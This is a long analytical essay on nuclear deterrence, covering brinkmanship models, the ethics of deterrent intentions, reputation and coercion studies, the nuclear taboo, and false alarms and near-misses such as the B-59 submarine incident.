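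Keeping people in the system preserves some of the original problem, because the officers in the bunker would face the same final choice as a president. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have made the threat more believable to Americans. Its main advantage was probably that a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would still be possible if he were killed. But he also accepted the risk that a few isolated officers might wrongly conclude from faulty sensors and a broken telephone line that the country had been destroyed.

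British prime ministers decide in advance how submarine commanders should respond if an attack destroys the British government. On taking office, each writes a letter by hand to the commander of every missile submarine, who may open it only after such an attack. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

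The letters settle who decides, but they do little to make retaliation more likely. A prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out. The enemy has to guess, and on the figures above, even a small chance that the letter orders retaliation is enough to deter an attack. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said publicly that he would never use nuclear weapons, which would have undermined the deterrent had he become prime minister. The letters are also risky because the prime minister writes them without knowing who will attack or why, and a commander who has lost contact for a reason other than an attack might open one by mistake.

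None of these devices does much for a place like Berlin. A state might plausibly automate its answer to the destruction of its capital, but few would trust a machine to start a nuclear war over a skirmish on a border. (States also stake their reputations on such threats, so that backing down carries a later cost.)

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war. Someone who makes such a threat does not fully control the outcome, or as Schelling put it, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty could come from accidents, third parties, faults in how governments make decisions, or processes that nobody quite understands. He compared a crisis to rocking a boat. If a man threatens to drown himself and his companion on purpose, the companion may ignore him, but if he rocks the boat, both can see that it might tip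 over.

A leader can scale down a huge threat by threatening only a chance of carrying it out. A president unwilling to lose 1,000 for the sake of 10 might accept a half-percent risk of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 5. In his 1962 article *Nuclear Strategy in Europe*, Schelling argued that American nuclear weapons stationed near the front were valuable for a similar reason. They might not help win a land war, but they made a Soviet invasion more likely to end in nuclear war, whatever anyone in Washington wanted at the time.

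Brinkmanship means applying pressure by deliberately raising such a shared risk. It appeals mostly to a state that cares a great deal about something it cannot defend by ordinary means. NATO was in that position in the 1950s, and Pollack says Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are in it now. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, proposes the same approach for Taiwan.

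### Powell's auction in risk

How much risk should a state run? In Powell's model a crisis can end in three ways. A state wins, which is worth *w*, or gives in, which costs *s*, or events get out of control, which costs *d*. Standing firm at a risk *r* is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and giving in is worth −*s*. Standing firm is therefore at least as good as long as *r* is no greater than

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

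Powell calls *R* the state's resolve. It is the largest risk the state would run if it were sure that the other side would then back down.

If the stake is worth 10, disaster brings a loss of 1,000, and surrender forfeits only the stake, then *R* is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

| Risk of disaster | Expected value of standing firm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9 |
| 0.5% | about 5 |
| 1% | slightly below 0 |
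| 2% | about −10 |
| 5% | about −41 |

If giving in also meant a loss of 10, for instance through humiliation at home, resolve would double to about 2%. Resolve therefore depends on what each side has at stake in the quarrel, which is why two arsenals do not simply cancel out. A rival whose stake is worth only 4 has a resolve of about 0.4%. If both sides know these figures, the rival knows it would give way first, so it never starts the crisis.

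A crisis begins only when the balance of resolve is unclear. If each side thinks it is probably the more determined, each pushes a little, expecting the other to stop. When neither stops, each learns that the other is tougher than it had supposed, and the pushing continues until one gives in or war starts. Powell compares this to an auction in which the state that bids the higher risk wins, but both states have to run the risk at which the lower bidder dropped out. Bids are usually well below resolve, because holding on longer improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In one example, each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state with a resolve of 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%.

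The 1% limit in the example applies only to risk that a state has yet to run. Suppose a government accepts a 0.6% risk because it expects the other side to fold, and the other side does not fold. A further 0.6% still looks worthwhile if victory now seems certain, since the first 0.6% is in the past. Each risk is below the limit, but together they come to about 1.2%, which is more than the stake was worth at the start. States in the simple version of Powell's model avoid this because they decide beforehand how long to hold on, but governments in a real crisis may not.

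Leaders would also need some idea of what the risk is, and nobody in a crisis can tell 0.5% from 2%. There is evidence that leaders have at least thought in terms of risk. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices. They were also very reluctant to go further, which some critics took as evidence against the theory. Powell answers that brinkmanship only requires leaders to dislike giving in more than they dislike the risk.

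Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing in *International Security*, add that leaders differ in their tolerance of risk and in their self-control, so two presidents facing the same stakes might stop escalating at very different points.

In the model, a state protected by missile defense presses harder. If the defense halves the expected loss from a disaster to 500, the state's resolve in the example rises from about 1% to about 2%. Powell concludes that unless the defense is extremely effective, it is likely to raise the chance of nuclear weapons striking the United States.

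Brinkmanship thus makes an otherwise unbelievable threat usable by creating a real chance that it will be carried out. Under this theory the threat works because of that danger, so a long run without war does not by itself mean that states had found a safe way to threaten each other. If every nuclear crisis had carried a 1% risk of disaster, seventy crises would have given about an even chance of at least one. At a risk of 0.1% each, the chance would have been about 7%. Powell also warns against relying on the calmer years after 1962, when the crises over Berlin and Cuba had already made the balance of resolve clearer. New nuclear rivals might still have to discover the balance between them.

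### When fighting creates the risk

In the simplest version of brinkmanship, a crisis creates risk just by continuing, and armies hardly matter. Powell revised this in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where a challenger can use more force to improve its chance of winning, but doing so raises the risk of nuclear war. When that risk rises more steeply with force, highly violent fighting becomes less likely and less violent fighting more likely. *Threading the Needle* (2025) concludes from the same trade-off that a threat against a nuclear-armed state works better if the challenger has a conventional option that can succeed without crossing the line it wants to avoid.

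*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models the fighting itself. Let *m* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The war turns nuclear at a rate *n* and ends conventionally at a rate α/(*m*(1 − *m*)), where α is a constant that sets how quickly conventional wars end. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. With *n* at 1% a week and α at 0.05, an evenly matched war has about a 4.8% chance of turning nuclear. If one side is 90% likely to win, the chance falls to about 1.8%, because the war ends sooner.

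A state may therefore reduce the danger by attacking with more force. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively, when earlier theory would have predicted restraint. His model leaves out the possibility that a larger or faster attack is itself more likely to provoke a nuclear response, and he says future research should explore this.

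He also finds that nuclear risk can weaken a threat. The risk makes war worse for the challenger, which helps deterrence, but also for the defender. If the challenger already doubted that the defender would fight for an ally, the added danger gives him more reason to doubt it. The defender may then need a larger conventional army than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. This seems right for Berlin-type cases, and it means that leaving something to chance does not remove the credibility problem, because the defender must still be willing to take the risk.

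### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers took up the same problem as a moral question. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail because spies or leaks would expose it, so the nation must intend to carry out the threat. That intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and achieve very little, and it would clearly be wrong.

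1. When enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one ought to do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate has by far the best expected consequences here, and only a small risk of leading to retaliation.
3. So it is right to form the intention.
4. It would be wrong to retaliate.
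5. So it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.

The conclusion contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle is very plausible. A man who plans to murder his neighbor, and fails only because the neighbor dies of a heart attack first, is hardly better than a murderer. Kavka thinks deterrence is an exception because an intention normally matters through the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention by itself changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the occasion to retaliate never arises.

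The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued instead that because using nuclear weapons is impermissible, intending to use them is too, so deterrence that depends on this intention is wrong even if it works. Dworkin also discusses this view in *Nuclear Intentions*. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls it the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it, though he believes there are other strong moral arguments against the policy. The dispute is about whether an intention can be wrong regardless of what it prevents. Anyone who thinks it can will deny Kavka's first premise, which lets consequences decide when the stakes are high enough.

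Kavka then raises a difficulty that matters more for credibility, which is that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention, however useful it would be. He knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and he cannot sincerely plan to ignore them by force of will alone. He would have to make himself a worse person, perhaps through re-education, so that when the time came he would want revenge more than he wanted to spare the innocent. Kavka concludes that it could be right to corrupt oneself, and even that it could be wrong for a nation to reform if it already has the vengeful intention.

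One objection is that bluffing would be easier than ruining one's own character. Kavka answers that a person can bluff while trying to acquire the real intention, and that if the disaster is large enough, even a small improvement in the odds of preventing it justifies the attempt. Thomas Nagel had objected that no one can justifiably sacrifice their integrity, since someone who does the right thing keeps it. Kavka replies that doing the right thing can still make someone a worse person later.

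### Gauthier and Lewis on carrying out the threat

David Gauthier (1984), in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, denied that a rational person has to corrupt himself to intend retaliation. An example shows the appeal of his view. Suppose an attack would do the defender 100 units of harm, and retaliating would add another 20. Without a real intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20%, so the expected loss is 20. With the intention, the chance falls to 1%, and the expected loss is 1% of 120, or 1.2, including the harm from retaliating if deterrence fails.

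1. It is rational to adopt the policy that best serves one's ends.
2. A policy of real deterrence can be the best one, even after counting the cost of carrying out the threat.
3. Whoever accepts a policy as rational cannot consistently reject the actions it requires.

So if the attack comes, it is rational to retaliate, even though the same act would be irrational outside the context of deterrence.

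David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He accepted most of this, including the claim that forming the intention can be rational, but rejected the third premise. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions with different effects. In the example, forming the intention cuts the expected loss from 20 to 1.2, while retaliating raises the loss from 100 to 120. Lewis judged each action on its own merits, so he could call the first right and the second wrong without contradicting himself. He admitted it was unfortunate that the right action might cause the wrong one.

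Lewis seems to be correct that the two verdicts are consistent, but his position leaves open how a rational person could acquire the intention while expecting to reject the act later. He considers this in a footnote. Implanting an intention seems to mean implanting a desire to carry it out, which would give the person a reason to retaliate. Lewis answers that retaliation would satisfy the new desire but would still not serve the person's desires as a whole. This saves the argument, but his rational deterrer must now have tampered with his own motives, whereas Gauthier's only has to make a decision.

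If Gauthier is right, perfectly rational enemies could deter each other just by knowing that they were both rational. If Lewis is right, each would have to look for evidence that the other had changed itself, or built a machine, to ensure retaliation. This might be easier for AI systems that could inspect one another. On either view, a party that has actually committed itself to retaliating will do so if deterrence fails.

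Lewis called the paradox "completely bogus" as applied to American nuclear policy. It arises only if nothing will deter the enemy except a real intention to carry out a useless massacre. Retaliation might serve some purpose, or at least seem to at the time. The enemy might also fear rage or confusion more than any settled plan, and uncertainty alone might be enough to stop him. Kavka, too, expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, although he noted that strategists often insisted that deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate.

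The British letters suggest that strategists were too quick to insist on this. As Kavka observes, a bluff is hard to keep up for a group that has to make decisions together, but a single leader can keep one to himself. The crews who would launch the weapons cannot all be bluffing, since they have to train for it in earnest, but a president or prime minister may have privately decided never to give the order. If several Cold War leaders did so, the record of non-use would look the same as it does now, and the threats in those years would have been less real than either side believed.

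## Reputation, nuclear coercion and the norm against use

Until somebody attacks, a leader who has secretly decided never to retaliate looks exactly like one who would. This makes it hard for a state to earn a reputation for carrying out nuclear threats. Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 30% chance that a state would retaliate, and this is enough to deter him. After ten years without an attack, his estimate should still be 30%, because he would have held back even if the state had been bluffing.

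Any reputation therefore has to come from other behavior. Schelling argued that giving way to Soviet probes around the world would invite bolder ones, and President Truman defended the Korean intervention on similar grounds. Domestic politics may also affect a state's reputation. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* cites an aide to the Speaker of the House, who reported that President Reagan's firing of striking air traffic controllers had impressed Soviet officials.

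### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. A price war in the 19th town can't change that, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals therefore open shops, and the chain earns 40. Common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to deter the rest. If the chain fought three and the other 17 then stayed out, it would earn 85. Selten accepted the argument for sharing but said that in the chain's place he would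 still try to deter the rivals.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in 1982. Suppose the rivals see a small chance that the owner enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would show that he is ordinary. Suppose also that a rival opens only if he thinks a price war is less than 50% likely. In the last town an ordinary owner would share, so the rival stays out only if there is at least a 50% chance that the owner enjoys price wars. One town earlier, an ordinary owner will sometimes fight to protect the last town, so a 25% chance is enough. The required chance halves with each additional town remaining, and with ten left it is just under one in a thousand. If the rivals initially see a one in a thousand chance that the owner enjoys price wars, the first 11 of the 20 stay out.

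The rivals learn nothing about the owner in those 11 quiet towns, so their doubt stays at one in a thousand. A doubt this small can therefore sustain a long run of unexecuted threats without growing.

This model fits nuclear retaliation between major powers badly. An ordinary owner fights a competitor in one town to protect profits in later towns, and has no such reason to fight in the last town. A government that has lost its cities is in much the same position, because it has few later disputes to win. The only part of the model that still applies is the initial uncertainty about whether this particular leader would want revenge. That uncertainty may be enough to deter an attack, since even a small chance of retaliation can do so, but concern for reputation does not add to it.

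The model fits better if the threatener would survive carrying out the threat. A nuclear state that used one weapon against a country unable to retaliate would still face future disputes, and other states would be watching. An extortionist with many victims is even closer to Selten's chain store.

### Do states judge one another by past behavior?

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War, including those over Morocco and Bosnia, and concluded that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to character but attribute backing down to circumstances, so they do not expect the adversary to back down again. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for toughness but rarely one for weakness.

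In *The Credibility of Power*, Press studied how German leaders judged the credibility of Britain and France during the crises of the 1930s, when both countries repeatedly gave way. He argued that the Germans looked at the balance of power and at how much the other side had at stake, and found that they did not base their judgments on whether the two countries had kept past commitments. He reached the same conclusions about American officials in the Cold War.

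Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that these studies looked for the effect of reputation too late, after a crisis had begun. A state that backs down shows that it cares little about the issue or is reluctant to accept the losses of fighting. Its adversaries adjust their estimate of its interests and may never mention the incident again. By the time another crisis starts, the state's reputation is already part of what its adversaries call its interests. The effect should be visible earlier, in which countries others choose to challenge.

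They tested this on 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country got a bad mark if it had yielded without using force and a good one if it had used force and won. Each mark faded to nothing over ten years.

- A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years, after allowing for how many disputes it had been in.
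- When they left out the state it had yielded to, the increase was still about 60%, so onlookers draw conclusions too.
- A country with no recent victory was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.
- A change of leader did not clear the record.

Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

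Countries that yield may have weaknesses that the data do not capture, so some of the effect may not be due to reputation. It did survive a test that compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, and I would trust it more than the silence of diplomatic archives. -->

The finding is also of little use to a state that wants a reputation for carrying out nuclear threats. A reputation earned in one dispute carries over best to similar disputes, and the only similar case is 1945, when the United States used nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none.

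Reputations can also mislead. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had settled its colonial disputes without force since Suez in 1956. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo rightly cite his reasoning as evidence that past conduct matters, but Britain's past conduct misled him, since Britain fought for the islands and won.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

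Two articles in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* seemed to give opposite answers about whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. One, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who later expanded their work into a book, used a list of compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, the list has 210 threats. Nuclear states made 50 of them and succeeded in ten, or 20%, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time. Even against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time.

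Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats lack credibility because the threatener rarely has much at stake, usually has conventional forces that could achieve the same goal, and would face an international backlash for using the bomb. They do not think, however, that nuclear weapons make threats weaker.

Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, comprising 52 pairings of states, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win. He argues that the superior side would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will run a greater risk of one in a contest of brinkmanship. In Powell's formula, with a stake of 10, reducing the loss from disaster from 1,000 to 800 raises the largest acceptable risk only from about 1% to 1.2%, while reducing it to 100 raises the limit to 9%. Superiority should therefore matter a great deal if it can nearly disarm the enemy,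 and very little if both sides would be ruined anyway. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser makes the related criticism that Kroenig has not overturned the older case against superiority under mutually assured destruction.

Sechser and Fuhrmann measured whether targets met a demand, and compared nuclear states with all others. Kroenig measured who came out ahead in a crisis, which may have involved deterrence, compellence or both, and compared nuclear states only with each other. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he argued that his result held up across many tests. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed the data and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable coding choices. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, expect such instability because they think different nuclear crises follow different logics.

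Success rates are also a poor measure of bargaining power. In a hypothetical from another Duck of Minerva post, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley also questions how Sechser and Fuhrmann coded which state was the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis.

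### Ten nuclear demands

Neither data set tests nuclear threats as such, because most of its cases do not contain one. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found nuclear threats in only 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 cases and 17% of Kroenig's 52. They therefore listed the occasions since 1945 when a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or tacit nuclear threat, and found ten.

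| Date | Threatener and target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No* |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
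| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No* |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism | No |

\* The target did what the threatener wanted, but very likely for other reasons.

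Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The successes are also less impressive than they look. Japan surrendered after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and historians still dispute how much the Soviet invasion of Manchuria contributed. In the Cuban crisis, Downes and Glaser credit both sides with some success.

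The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 shows how a threat can become believable even when the state making it has no record of carrying out such threats. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted border talks, and in June its bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. Mao ignored this because he did not think the Soviet leaders cared enough about the border. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on those facilities, and the director of the CIA leaked the news. China started evacuating cities and digging shelters, and on October 7 it agreed to talks without conditions. It conceded nothing in the talks, so Sechser and Fuhrmann call the Soviet success feeble.

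Downes and Glaser conclude that the outcome of such contests depends on what each side learns during the crisis. A state that expects a nuclear threat and cares little about the issue gives way early, so the states that remain are usually about equally determined. But a large nuclear advantage should help when the threat is a surprise, because the target had no chance to give way beforehand.

Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear states have won many concessions without demanding them. A frightened neighbor might give way before anyone made a demand, and no list of threats would include that concession. But large concessions would be noticeable, and a target usually does better to wait, since the demand may never come.

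Very little of this record concerns extortion. Most of the ten demands were meant to reverse something the target had recently done or to end a conflict already under way. The two Berlin demands come closest to extortion, because the Soviet Union was trying to make the Western powers give up a position they had held for years. Both failed, which is mildly encouraging, but why they failed matters more than how many did. If nuclear demands fail because using the bomb would have serious consequences for the state making the threat and the stakes are usually small, an extortionist who could carry out a threat with few consequences would not face the same obstacle.

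Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results matter for how a victim responds to a threat. If yielding once doubles the chance of another challenge, and onlookers also take note, a victim has good reason to refuse even when a single payment would be a smaller loss than the threatened harm. But refusal also forces the threatener to carry out the threat or back down. A policy of never paying reduces losses from surrender but may increase losses from executed threats, at least until extortionists learn that the victim means it.

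### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, President Putin warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September, after a defeat near Kharkiv, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means, said he was not bluffing, and annexed four Ukrainian regions.

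Most of these Russian threats were meant to deter, and their results were mixed. NATO countries sent no troops to fight and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, probably in part because they feared nuclear war. But they sent rocket artillery, tanks and fighter aircraft, and in November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson six weeks after Russia annexed it, and invaded Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of this.

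An observer might conclude that the threats were empty. Suppose Western officials initially saw a 10% chance that Russia meant its warnings about arms deliveries, and suppose that if Russia did mean them, it would have acted on half of them. The officials' estimate should fall to about 5% after they ignored one warning and Russia did not act, and to about a third of 1% after five.

This calculation applies only to warnings of the same kind. Western governments chose which lines to cross, and in what order, by what looked safest. Their experience with supplying tanks is weak evidence of what Russia would do if it were about to lose Crimea. Bunn reports that American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. But the estimate shows that 77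 years of non-use had not persuaded those agencies that nuclear threats were empty. As Press would expect, they seem to have considered what Russia stood to lose.

Unexecuted threats therefore seem to lose force when opponents repeatedly defy them without consequence, not simply with age. This is dangerous for a state that bluffs often, because its opponents may defy a threat it intends to carry out. Downes and Glaser warn that a losing Russia might still demand a settlement under nuclear threat, and that its interests would give the demand some credibility.

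### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot explain why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against countries that had no way to retaliate. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999 that a "nuclear taboo" helps explain this. She compared American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, and found that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as a different and unacceptable kind of weapon. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) traces the norm to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories of Hiroshima kept people aware of what the weapons could do.

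One can model the norm as a penalty, *N*, added to the cost of mounting a strike in the first-strike formula. It represents the lost allies, sanctions and lasting disgrace that follow from using the bomb. Against a victim that cannot retaliate, a strike that is sure to work and costs 1 to mount is worthwhile for any prize above 1. If *N* is 50, the prize has to be worth more than 51. Against a nuclear rival that could do damage of 1,000, with a one in ten chance of disarming it, the same *N* raises the threshold only from 9,010 to 9,510. The norm therefore restrains a state most when its victim cannot deter it by threatening retaliation. It also makes demands backed by nuclear threats less believable, which may be one reason so few have succeeded.

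Surveys have cast doubt on how strong the taboo is. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans became much more willing to support a nuclear strike when told it would work better than a conventional one. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which the alternative to a nuclear strike was an invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans. Nearly 60% of respondents said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians.

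These results count against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about *N*, because a president also has to consider allies, neutral countries and future enemies, and the respondents were answering a hypothetical question with no consequences for them. The norm is probably better understood as a strong expectation, with serious consequences for leaders who break it. It depends on third parties being able and willing to punish a violation, and it could weaken quickly if one state used a nuclear weapon and suffered little for it.

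In July 2026, with no treaty left to limit American and Russian forces, Woolf suggested that nuclear states begin to strengthen these norms by reissuing their earlier statements. Three of them did so on November 19, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

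The sentence condemns nuclear war without ruling out nuclear threats, and a leader could claim that a single small strike was not a nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence in 1985, and Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in repeating it on January 3, 2022, eight weeks before Putin put his nuclear forces on alert.

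## False alarms, accidents and near-misses

Governments that agree a nuclear war must never be fought can still start one by mistake. A warning system may report an attack that isn't happening, and a leader may retaliate. An officer may fire a weapon without permission, or a weapon may go off by accident. A crisis may escalate through a series of moves that each looked limited to the side making them. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, calls a war inadvertent if it begins because one state misreads an exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction as an attack or a provocation. Bunn points out that launching after a false alarm is still a deliberate, though mistaken, decision.

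These dangers make each other worse. If a warhead exploded by accident in peacetime, its owner would probably realize what had happened. In a crisis, crews handle more weapons more hurriedly, so an accident is more likely, and leaders are more likely to blame the enemy for it.

### Always and never

People who run a nuclear arsenal want the weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. For instance, a lock that needs a code stops a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal one if the code doesn't get through.

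The political scientist Scott Sagan reviewed Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar. He writes that engineers at Sandia National Laboratory designed devices to prevent a warhead from detonating if someone dropped it or it caught fire. The engineers had to fight for years to get the devices installed, often against Air Force officials who feared they would reduce readiness.

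On September 18, 1980, a 21-year-old repairman dropped a socket from his wrench in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced, and pierced the missile's skin, causing fuel to spray out. That night the missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead through the silo door. The warhead landed about 200 yards away and did not go off.

Extra safeguards can also backfire, according to Sagan, by making a system more complex and its operators more complacent. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Nobody had double-checked them because everyone assumed that someone else would. Three inspectors who each independently miss 1% of errors will together miss one in a million. If each relaxes because of the other two and misses half, they will together miss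 one in eight, far more than the 1% that one careful inspector would miss alone.

### Launch on warning

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon mistakenly told Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said afterwards that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The false alarm came from a radar that had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

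A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them while the enemy's are still in the air. This policy, launch on warning, avoids Wohlstetter's problem of surviving the attack, but after a false alarm the government may fire at an enemy that has not attacked. The Pentagon calls it "launch under attack", and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that American war plans still contain such options. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, thought that adopting the option in the late 1970s weakened an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was really happening.

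How much should an alarm worry anyone? Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance on a given day, the sensors catch 99% of attacks, and a false alarm occurs on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The sensors are right on 99.9% of quiet days, and yet 99% of their alarms are false, because attacks are so much rarer than mistakes.

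This result changes a great deal with the starting probability and with a second, independent sensor of the same quality.

| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor sees nothing | If both sensors report an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |

An alarm that is almost certainly false on a quiet day has about an even chance of being real in a severe crisis. A second sensor helps greatly in both cases, but only if the same events don't cause false alarms in both sensors. If a common cause, such as a harmless rocket that both can detect, set off both on 1 day in 10,000, a double alarm on a quiet day would have about a 9% chance of being real, instead of 91%.

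With the same figures, a state that launched on any single alarm would start a war by mistake about every three years. Requiring two independent alarms would reduce this to about once in 2,700 years, but the state would miss 2% of attacks instead of 1%. With the common cause included, the two-alarm rule would lead to a mistaken war about every 27 years. A state that waits for explosions avoids the mistake entirely, but this is safe only if enough of its weapons will survive them. Because missile submarines are likely to survive, they protect against false alarms as well as against attack.

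Real warning systems had many more alarms than the example assumes. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted them for the 18 months up to June 1980 in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what the sensors had picked up, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four of these episodes reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which is an average of one every four and a half months. None reached the last level, which would have brought in the president. If an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance each day, about 1 in 740 threat assessment conferences would have concerned a real attack.

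### B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on October 1, 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of October 27, at the height of the missile crisis, B-59 ran out of battery power and had to surface while American ships and aircraft were hunting it. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a translation of the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. He describes planes passing 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, cannon fire and depth charges. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and he couldn't understand what was happening.

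Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought the war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

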